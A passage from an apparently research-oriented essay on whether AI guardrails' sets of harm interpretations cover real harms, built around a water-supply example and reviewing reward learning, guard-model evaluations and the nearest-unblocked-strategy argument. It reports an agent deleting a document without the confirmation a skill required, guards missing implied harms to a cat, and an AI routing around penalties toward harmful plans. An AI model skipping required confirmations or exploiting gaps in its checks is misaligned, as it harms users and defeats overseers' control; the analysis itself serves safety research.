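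Every version of the definition needs a utility, even if a designer puts many versions with different defaults and options into the hypothesis set. If the utility depends only on money and on whether a person is well at the end of the week, no default or list of options will make the definition cover the harm from ten years of lead exposure.

Formal definitions of harm work best where the utility is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help an expert classify things, where harm occurs if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help. The user sets a limit on expected harm, and the method looks for settings that stay within it. The definition leaves little out because a wrong answer is the only harm considered. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm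 for AI agents more generally, relative to the agent's own internal model, but it assumes a yes-or-no utility that experiments already track, which a general guardrail lacks.

### Learning weights from people

A designer who cannot write down the utility may still be able to list the features it depends on, without fixing their weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot. It treats the reward function a designer writes (the formula that scores the robot's behaviour) as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

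Their reward functions are weighted sums of features. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$, and let $w$ be the weights that would capture what the designer really wants. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot meets on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. In other words, designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour they like in the environment they have in mind. If that environment has no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Zero times any weight is zero, so the designer's reward is no evidence at all about the weight on lava, and the posterior keeps every possibility that the prior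 allowed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a map with 70% dirt and 30% grass, wanting the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the reward did not penalize. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava. A second robot sampled reward weights from the posterior and chose the path that did best under the worst weights in the sample, much as a conservative bound relies on the most pessimistic hypothesis. This robot reliably avoided the lava.

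In that version, the robot had a feature for lava. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square and no lava indicator. The results were about as good as before when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was likely to label some lava as target.

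The method can therefore handle a danger that the designer forgot to penalise, as long as the features distinguish it from safe things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the prior must include a reasonable approximation of the true reward, and that describing terrain by its red, green and blue values would probably prevent this. Suppose lava's colour is exactly halfway between the colours of dirt and the target. Any weighted sum of the colour values then puts lava's reward halfway between the other two, so no weights can make lava the worst of the three. In the city, a feature for metals in tap water could make Plan B look risky even if nobody had thought to give that feature a weight, but features for only cost, taste and same-day illness could not.

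This caution has drawbacks. The robot avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if both are new to it. Its choices also depend on a reference point, because shifting the zero of the features can change which action has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each path with the robot's average behaviour in training. That average plays much the same role as the default in a formal definition of harm.

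*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write separate rewards for several environments. This makes rewards easier to design, but each environment provides evidence only about the features that vary in it. Combining environments does not create new features.

### Letting a model interpret the rule

Language can express far more than a fixed list of features. A designer can write a rule such as "no resident may be poisoned" and let a trained model supply interpretations of it, each with its own meaning of harm. The most developed proposal of this kind is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

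Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want to train a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. Its training data record most ordinary text only as something that somebody said. If a water company said its water was safe, the predictor has to estimate whether that was true.

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to have semantic coverage, so it must not confidently rule out what the designers meant unless the data logically exclude it. Its probabilities must reflect any remaining ambiguity. For example, if the city's rule could refer to sudden or slow poisoning and the engineers meant both, the predictor should not be nearly certain that the rule means only sudden poisoning.

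Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage. They argue for this but do not prove it, and they recommend language tests to check it. Their first argument is that existing language models are evidently skilled with language, but they concede that this skill does not guarantee that a statement inside the predictor has the meaning people intend. For that they rely mainly on what they call semantic anchoring, the idea that a statement gets its meaning from all the observations it helps to explain. For example, medical papers, court rulings and everyday conversations in many languages call long exposure to lead "lead poisoning". If "poisoned" meant "collapsed within a day" in the predictor, all these uses would need separate explanations, which would make the description of the data longer, and the method favours shorter descriptions.

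The other argument is that language is compositional, so people can understand new sentences made of familiar parts. A predictor that has learned what "slowly", "poison" and "old pipes" mean should be able to interpret a new rule that combines them.

These arguments are fairly convincing for lead, and ordinary usage might even support a broader reading of the guardrail than the engineers intended. The arguments are weaker for a harm that nobody has described, because no existing usage fixes its meaning and it may not be a combination of familiar parts.

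They are also weaker where people disagree about values. The predictor's statements must describe determinate properties of the world, so "red is the best colour" enters the data only as something a person said. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor will converge to the truth about morality, and they limit their accuracy claims to statements with determinate truth values. The statement that an action harms someone sometimes has no determinate truth value, as in the dispute about the missed tumour.

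The paper also requires the set to contain at least one correct causal model of the world, meaning one that gives exactly the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues find this plausible because their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to prefer their set to a short list of models. But a correct model of the pipes and of human bodies does not determine which outcomes the designers should count as harm.

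A reading that the predictor has not excluded may still have little influence, because this guardrail uses a single probability for the harmful event, averaged over the readings by weight. Suppose the reading that includes lead has 1% of the weight and puts the risk of Plan B at 70%, while all the other readings put it at 3%. The average is 3.7%. If the lead reading had half the weight, the average would be 36.5%. The definition of semantic coverage gives no number for "confidently", so it is unclear whether a weight of 1% would satisfy it. A conservative bound over all these readings would be 70% in either case.

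### Does the harmful event have to be right?

Semantic coverage concerns how the predictor interprets the harmful event, $H$, that the designers wrote down. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of $H$ to people. They think that choosing an $H$ that can withstand optimization might already solve alignment, but they say $H$ "does not need to be perfect" for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

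Their theorem measures how dangerous a predictor $Q$ is by

$$a_H(Q) = \big[\operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded } Q) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{no answers})\big]_+.$$

Here $P_n$ is the ideal posterior, the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The formula compares the odds of $H$ when the system deploys $Q$ behind the guardrail with the odds when it never answers. A predictor is dangerous if the difference exceeds a limit the designers choose.

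The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. To calculate it, Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training and multiply it by the most that training can increase such a share. They argue that the product should be small, because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

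The reply is mostly fair as a defence of this theorem. Training does not reward the predictor for causing or preventing $H$, so the predictor has no incentive to exploit imperfections in $H$. Training does depend on $H$, because the method requires enough training questions about it, but the predictor still learns to answer those questions honestly.

The reply does not help someone who wants to know whether the system is safe, because the theorem defines a predictor as dangerous only if it raises the odds of $H$. Suppose the designers choose acute poisoning as $H$ and accept a 2% risk. A perfect predictor correctly gives Plan B a 2% chance of causing acute poisoning, so the guardrail lets the plan through, and the predictor is not dangerous by the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a guarded system using the ideal posterior would be safe enough, but this assumption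 also covers only $H$.

If $H^*$ is the real harm, then for any plan

$$P(H^*) \;\le\; P(H) + P(H^* \text{ and not } H).$$

The guardrail controls only $P(H)$. Plan B has a real risk of 70% and a 2% chance of $H$, so the last term is at least 68%. An imperfect $H$ is good enough if that term is small for every plan the guardrail will evaluate, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

It also offers little protection against harms that require only one error. In an illustration by Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns of conversation with each of them. If 1% of comparable predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20{,}000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000. Plan B requires only one wrong approval, so the same rough calculation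 gives 1%. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the nonprofit LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions and notes that it does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

### Including everything a computer can express

A designer can avoid choosing interpretations by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving shorter programs more weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest such a prior for their causal models because it is broad and does not reflect preferences about what happens. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

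This set omits a meaning of harm only if no program captures it. The more common problem is probably that the right meaning gets too little weight. Suppose two programs contain the same model of the world, but one counts only acute poisoning as harm and is 200 bits long, while the other captures the real harm and is 300 bits long. The shorter program starts with $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as much weight. If both predict the same observations, no amount of data will change this ratio. A tiny $\alpha$ would let the guardrail include the longer program, but also a vast number of others, some of which classify every action as harmful.

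The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If the language includes English, as Bengio and colleagues propose, a hypothesis can refer to harm with one short word. But the hypothesis's meaning then depends on how the predictor interprets that word, so the argument needs semantic anchoring again. In practice, nobody can run every program, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior over them.

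### Three ways to lose the right meaning

A guardrail can miss the harm in Plan B for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. There may be no hypothesis that expresses the right meaning of harm, the right meaning may have too little weight, or the search for pessimistic readings may not find it.

| Reason for the failure | Add new concepts or features | Lower α | Search more thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
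| No hypothesis expresses the meaning | can help | no help | no help |
| The meaning has too little weight | no help | can help | no help |
| The search misses the meaning | no help | no help | can help |

In the colour-coded lava example, no hypothesis expresses the right meaning of harm. Somebody has to notice that the colour values are inadequate and add a feature that separates lava from safe terrain. If the right meaning is in the set but has too little weight, a designer who recognises it can raise its prior directly. It is harder to know that this is necessary when the set contains millions of programs that nobody has read.

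A guardrail with a very large set of meanings has to rely on a sample, so it can miss a meaning that has enough weight. If a meaning has 1% of the weight, 50 independent random draws will miss it about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a meaning with 0.05% of the weight, the guardrail would need about 6,000 draws.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in Lavaland. When their robot judged a whole path by one set of sampled weights, that set had to be pessimistic about every unfamiliar kind of terrain at once. The robot did substantially better when it chose the worst weights separately at each step. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each of 50 samples has an independent 50% chance of being pessimistic about each kind. The chance that at least one sample is pessimistic about all ten is only about 5%, but every kind will almost certainly have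 some sample that is pessimistic about it.

In the LawZero design, a component called the Explainer proposes a small number of statements that might help to answer a question, and the predictor can then average over them. If the question mentions somebody's claim that corrosive water will slowly poison residents, the Explainer must include that statement, but if nobody has made the claim, the Explainer has to generate the statement itself.

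An engineer who sees only the final figure cannot tell which of these failures has occurred, because the guardrail may report a risk of about 3% for Plan B in each case.

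## Testing whether a meaning is missing

The engineer cannot tell from the guardrail's own uncertainty that a meaning is missing. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's score by the total, so the posterior weights always add up to 1, however badly the whole set fits the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the set contains only the hypotheses that it lands heads 90% or 95% of the time. The 90% hypothesis gets practically all the weight, although it gives 500 or fewer heads a probability of less than 1 in $10^{220}$.

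That probability, unlike the weights, shows that both hypotheses are wrong. To test meanings of harm in the same way, a designer needs data that depend on what people consider harmful, usually people's reactions.

### A push that no hypothesis explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a check for missing hypotheses in a robot arm that learns from physical corrections. Earlier methods used every push to judge which of the robot's hypotheses was right, without testing whether any of them was. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away because it is carrying a cup too close to her body. If the robot's hypotheses omit distance from the person, and the push happens to lower the arm slightly, a robot using an ordinary learning method would learn that she wants the cup closer to the table.

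The check compares her push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. If she pushed mostly sideways, she probably wanted something else. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $u$ is the push she made, $u^*$ is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push. With seven dimensions, a push of squared size 1.2 where 1.0 would have been enough gives a $\hat\beta$ of 17.5. A push of squared size 8 gives 0.5. A low value suggests that the robot's set doesn't contain the reason for the push, although the person may just have been clumsy.

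To find out what counts as a low $\hat\beta$, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or the angle of the cup it carried. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. Values were close to zero for corrections to features missing from the model and significantly higher for corrections to included ones (p = 0.0017). The robot can use these measurements to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature in its model. The lower that probability, the less it learns from the push.

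Twelve participants then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot with the check behaved significantly more like the demonstrated ideal than a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the check made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). With the check, participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because the check prevents mistaken learning but doesn't help the robot learn what the participant intended.

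*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the check to complete demonstrations. The robot considered three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. For every combination of weights on these features, it estimated how closely the person seemed to be following that combination. If even the best combination fitted poorly, the robot could stop and ask for clarification.

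Twelve people guided the robot arm from a shelf to a table. When they were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that none of the robot's three features represented, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

The check could fail in both directions. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, so the robot assigned high confidence to the laptop being what mattered. The opposite problem arose when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's model included that feature, but its formula favoured dropping straight to the tabletop, while most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer, though all 12 together did.

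A city could apply this check to its water guardrail by recording how residents react to plans. If they protest against Plan B, and none of the three interpretations of harm predicts a protest, the set is probably missing an interpretation. But if Plan B also raised water bills, financial loss would explain the protests, and the missing interpretation could go unnoticed.

Bobu and colleagues also warn that a more expressive set of hypotheses can explain more reactions by accident. This is a serious problem for the very broad sets that designers use to avoid gaps. The set of all computer programs, for example, contains one that reproduces any finite record of protests, so a good fit means little unless the designer also checks how contrived the explanation is. Broadening the set makes a gap less likely but any remaining gap harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting much more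 human input, since each reaction may fit some hypothesis even when no hypothesis fits them all.

### Teaching the missing feature

In a later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks a person to teach it a new feature whenever $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. The teaching method comes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). The person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns the feature as a quantity that decreases along each path.

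*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people add, remove or broaden features in ordinary language. All these methods depend on a person who knows what is missing and can point to it.

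People also forget to show things they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations don't show which, because any weight on the laptop fits them equally well. The robot therefore says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a real robot, these targeted questions recovered the person's preferences significantly better than random ones. But the robot can only ask about features on a list it is given in advance.

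### Removing a known harm

Before anyone protests, a designer can also test a guardrail by removing a known harm from its set and checking whether the guardrail still catches it. The city could delete "breach of law" from its set and then submit illegal plans.

Researchers run similar tests on guard models, which screen the text going into or out of an AI system. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from a guard's training data. On three of them, the guard did about as well as it had with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. One likely reason is that a request to copy a film doesn't sound much like other dangerous requests. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores between 69.9% and 86.4% on four outside datasets, which included kinds of harm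 not explicitly included in its guard's training.

A guard can do well on such tests just by memorising its training labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) reduces this risk by defining its 52 test categories independently of the training categories, with different names and boundaries. It also requires the guard to identify the particular kind of harm, not just whether something is unsafe.

*ProGuard* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can detect a gap in a list of harms. It removed half the categories from a list and asked models whether unsafe content belonged to any that remained. Most models did poorly, but one trained for the task did significantly better. This matters because a guard model that blocks an unlisted harm without identifying it as unlisted gives the designer no reason to extend the list.

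All these tests probably make guards look better than they are. Testers can only remove harms they know about, and the language model inside the guard has usually read about those harms already. A guard that catches nine out of ten removed harms may still do much worse on harms that nobody has named.

### The same harm in other words

A guard may also miss a harm it can otherwise detect when the description is unfamiliar. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tests this on guards that screen instructions for robots. It pairs five tasks in a simulated kitchen with a total of 51 harmful reasons for doing them, each written in three versions. In the first version of one reason for turning on the stove, the speaker says that a cat likes to sit on the stovetop and that they want her to learn to stay off it. In the second, the speaker adds that the heat will burn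 her paws. In the third, the speaker says that they want to burn her paws.

The researchers set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. The table gives the share of instructions that each guard flagged and the share in which human annotators saw an intention to harm.

| | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 33% | 92% |
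| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The guards flagged nearly all the harms when the speaker announced them, so their idea of harm included burning a cat. But they failed to infer from the situation that the cat would be burned. Whatever its cause, this failure mattered in practice because one of the two robots completed its task in at least 95% of runs.

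The chat-based threshold was part of the problem. When Karne and Balaji reset it using 71 harmless robot instructions, the guards caught most harms that speakers stated as fact. But with false alarms on 1% to 3% of harmless instructions, 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs still ended with the task done and no warning. Allowing about 10% false alarms reduced this to 13% to 62%, but one guard then flagged 13 of the 51 harmless comparison instructions. Because the study is small, even a guard that flagged none of the 51 could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

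Bengio and colleagues propose wording tests to check that their predictor interprets statements as people intend them, which they call semantic coverage. Some tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as whether a claim is true and whether somebody made it. Others check that paraphrasing or translating a question doesn't change the answer, or that the predictor's answers are logically consistent when statements contradict or imply one another.

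Testing consequences could expose the problem with Plan B. If the plan gives children lead poisoning, it poisons residents, so "the plan poisons residents" must be at least as probable as "the plan gives children lead poisoning". A predictor that gives the lead statement a probability of 70% and the general one only 3% is misinterpreting "poisons". A paraphrase test could miss this mistake, because the predictor might interpret every synonym as sudden poisoning. However, someone can only write this consequence test if they have already thought of lead.

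Automatic search can try many more wordings than a person could. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 402 skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents. They turned each written safety rule into a forbidden pattern of events, and a language model varied ordinary user requests to get closer to that pattern. The search found breaches in 120 skills (29.9%). One skill required the user's confirmation "in interactive mode" before deleting a document. The agent judged that this did not apply to an autonomous system and deleted the document without asking, even though another language model had rated the skill's rules as clear. This kind of search is good at finding rules whose wording fails in practice, but it doesn't target harms that no rule covers, because its targets come from the written rules.

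### Estimating how much is unseen

A designer who has found some gaps will want to know how many are left. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for such questions while working on German Enigma ciphers. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a number of balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the probability that the next ball has a new colour.

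The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of draws whose colour has appeared exactly once. Suppose a city has a record of 400 harmful incidents, and 12 categories of harm appear only once. The estimated probability that the next incident belongs to a new category is then

$$\frac{12}{400} = 3\%.$$

To see why this works, we can imagine that any one of the 400 incidents happened last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other incident in the record shared its category, which is true of 12 of them.

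The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error can be as high as about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 400 incidents, that is a typical error of up to 3.9 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) adds that, without assumptions about how common the rare categories are, the error may not shrink toward zero relative to the true value, however many incidents the city records. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) is somewhat reassuring. With 400 independent incidents, the real unseen share has at most about a 2% chance of exceeding its expected value by 10 percentage points.

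The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If a clerk merges the 12 single incidents into six categories of two, the estimate falls from 3% to zero, although nothing in the city has changed.

The more serious problem is that the method assumes independent random draws, but an optimizer doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose 100 plans pass the guardrail and three of them cause a harm missing from the set. A random choice has a 3% chance of picking one of those three. But if those plans are cheap because they cause the missing harm, as with Plan B, an optimizer that looks for the cheapest plan will pick one of them every time.

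Good–Turing estimation can still work when a searcher has some limited choice over where to sample. In *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), a searcher chooses which of several sources to query next and separately estimates the unseen share for each. A team testing a guardrail could use this method to decide where to look for new harms. But each source still returns items at random, whereas an optimizer chooses specific items.

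### Adding the doubt to the guarantee

Since none of these tests can establish coverage, a designer should count the remaining doubt as part of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued for this in the case of catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might threaten humanity. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. If $p$ is that probability, $q$ the chance that the argument is flawed and $r$ the probability of a catastrophe when it is, the total risk is

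$$(1-q)\,p + q\,r.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same reasoning applies to a conservative bound. Let $c$ be the highest risk the guardrail allows for an action, $\delta$ the allowed chance that the true hypothesis loses too much weight, and $\eta$ the probability that coverage fails. If coverage holds and the true hypothesis keeps enough weight, an approved action has at most a probability $c$ of doing harm. If either condition fails, the cautious assumption is that harm is certain. Therefore

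$$P(\text{harm}) \le c + \delta + \eta.$$

With $c = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.10$, the limit is 0.12, and five-sixths of it comes from $\eta$. Making the guardrail ten times stricter lowers the limit only to 0.111.

For a task with 25 actions, the first term becomes $25c$, because each action carries its own risk. The other two terms count only once, because the theorem's protection of the true hypothesis covers all times at once, and the set either has coverage or lacks it. With a $c$ of 0.0001, the limit for the whole task is 0.1125, and almost all of that comes from doubts about the guarantee.

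The formula from Ord and colleagues allows a milder assumption than certain harm whenever coverage fails. It replaces $\eta$ with $\eta r$, where $r$ is the probability of harm if coverage has failed. For the routine dosing change, $r$ is 1% and the limit falls to 0.021. For Plan B, $r$ is 70% and the limit is 0.09. A designer who uses a small $r$ is therefore assuming that the optimizer will choose plans like the routine dosing change.

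Choosing $\eta$ is harder. For scientific arguments, Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough minimum. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Sets of interpretations have no obvious equivalent of a retraction. The final figure is therefore still a judgement, though tests with removed harms give some indication. A designer whose guardrail misses one removed harm in ten, for example, would find it hard to defend an $\eta$ of 1%.

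Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but they point out that when an argument gives an extremely low risk, almost any other figure is higher. They also say that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt, so safety arguments aren't hopeless. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. Two guardrails that learned about harm from the same texts would probably miss many of the same things, so both could fail close to 10% of the time.

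### A harm that leaves no trace

Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not establish whether the available data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and sometimes the data contain no such information.

Suppose the city adopts Plan B at a time when nobody measures lead in blood or suspects that it affects learning. The children do slightly worse at school than they would have with clean water, but their parents cannot see that difference and so have no reason to protest. The city's record of incidents stays at 400 and the estimate stays at 3%. Researchers cannot remove a category that has no name, or write a test sentence about an effect they have never imagined, so every test gives the same result as it would if the water were clean.

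## Why a capable optimizer finds what the set leaves out

An optimizer may often choose plans that cause a kind of harm missing from the set of interpretations, because harming someone is frequently an easy way to reach a goal. If it rarely chose such plans, the omission would matter little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, makes the general argument in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*.

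### The happiness machine

In Yudkowsky's story, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and heavily penalise this, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They forbid it to force any mind-altering drug on anyone. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, later to pay people to do it, and eventually to run advertisements persuading people to take it voluntarily.

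After one more penalty, the AI goes back to the garbage and the problem seems solved. But its capabilities keep growing until the programmers can no longer change its goal. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

Each penalty removes the highest-scoring plan but leaves the rest of the scoring unchanged. A plan very similar to the blocked one usually shares the features that made it score well, so it tends to rank next.

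Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the system must choose plans for their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours its neighbours. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works in the same way, but nobody can check every chemical that makes people feel good. Third, the system must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for a good position.

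Yudkowsky doubts that a few examples could supply the missing definition. "Poisonous" is a short word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" sounds simple only because the listener already shares the speaker's values.

He concludes that an AI should choose its plans from a list of approved kinds, rather than from everything that nobody has forbidden. But *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that a finite rulebook which approves only safe programs must omit infinitely many safe ones.

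### A blind spot shared by every interpretation

A conservative guardrail has an advantage over the programmers' patches because only one of its interpretations has to be right. If coverage holds, the guardrail blocks both a forbidden plan and the dangerous plans similar to it. If coverage fails, the guardrail lacks an exact definition of harm, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to any capable optimizer in a rich domain.

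The system is solving the problem

$$\max_a\; V(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i P(H_i \mid a) \le c,$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of plan $a$, $H_i$ is harm according to interpretation $i$, and $c$ is the risk threshold. The real harm, $H^*$, appears nowhere in the problem. If a plan's harm falls outside every $H_i$, its conservative bound can be as low as that of a harmless plan. Adding more pessimistic interpretations doesn't help if they share the same blind spot. For example, a thousand interpretations that ignore everything after the first year will all miss the effects of ten years of lead.

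In the water example, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2.5% would rule out Plan B as it stands, since its bound is 3% and Plan A's is 2%. But that 3% is Plan B's risk of breaking the law, which a careful legal review might reduce to 2% at little cost. The revised plan would then pass with the same amount of lead in the water.

Suppose the engineers discover the lead and add "lead poisoning" to the set. The next plan might release cadmium from old galvanised pipes and be worth 28, still far more than Plan A's 10. With a more general patch, such as "slow poisoning by any metal", the guardrail would have blocked that plan too.

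Bengio and colleagues list the related open problem of ensuring that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their concern is with errors in a trained estimator, but when coverage fails, the loophole exists even if the estimator calculates every probability correctly.

### From a rare failure to a likely one

An example from Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* shows how easily random checks miss a rare exception. The number 82,000 is the smallest above 1 that can be written with only the digits 0 and 1 in each of bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. A search that tries every number in order will find it, but someone who tried 1,000 different random numbers below 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of doing so, and might reasonably decide that no such number exists.

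The same applies to plans. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 passes the guardrail, is really harmful and outscores every harmless plan. If an optimizer examines $N$ independent plans and picks the best one that passes, it picks a harmful plan whenever it has examined at least one of this kind. The probability of that is

$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

The second column of the table gives this probability. The other columns apply when the guardrail lets every plan through and values follow a bell curve. In the third, harmful plans score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, and in the last, harm is unrelated to value.

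| Plans examined | Harmful plans always score highest | Harmful plans score higher on average | Harm unrelated to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | about 30% | 0.1% |

Searching harder makes a harmful choice more likely only when harm is related to value. Even a moderate link raises the probability of a harmful choice from 0.1% to about 30%.

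The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent. A search that produces 10,000 variations on a few ideas may explore no more than a few dozen independent plans would. But a search that improves its plans step by step may reach a harmful one much sooner than random sampling would. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the actual figure for a real guardrail.

To keep the probability in the second column at 1% for a search of 10,000 plans, designers would have to reduce the share of such plans to about one in a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans searched requires another tenfold reduction. The benefit of searching harder grows much more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that, for values that follow a bell curve, the best of $N$ independent samples averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the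 mean. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the best plan's actual average from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.9.

*From Curiosity to Caution* also shows that well-designed pessimism can improve the choice. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds something similar for AI systems that generate many answers and keep the one an imperfect judge scores highest. Past some number of answers, generating more provably makes the chosen one worse, and pessimism about the scores can prevent this. These results support conservative methods in general, but the pessimism works by penalising answers whose scores are uncertain. In the water example, all three interpretations agree that Plan B is low-risk, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

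### When omitted values are certain to suffer

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions an optimizer must eventually sacrifice whatever its objective omits. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources constrain the attributes jointly, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot optimizes a proxy objective that includes fewer than $L$ of the attributes and always increases with each one it includes.

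Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and get a better proxy score, so it would not have settled there.

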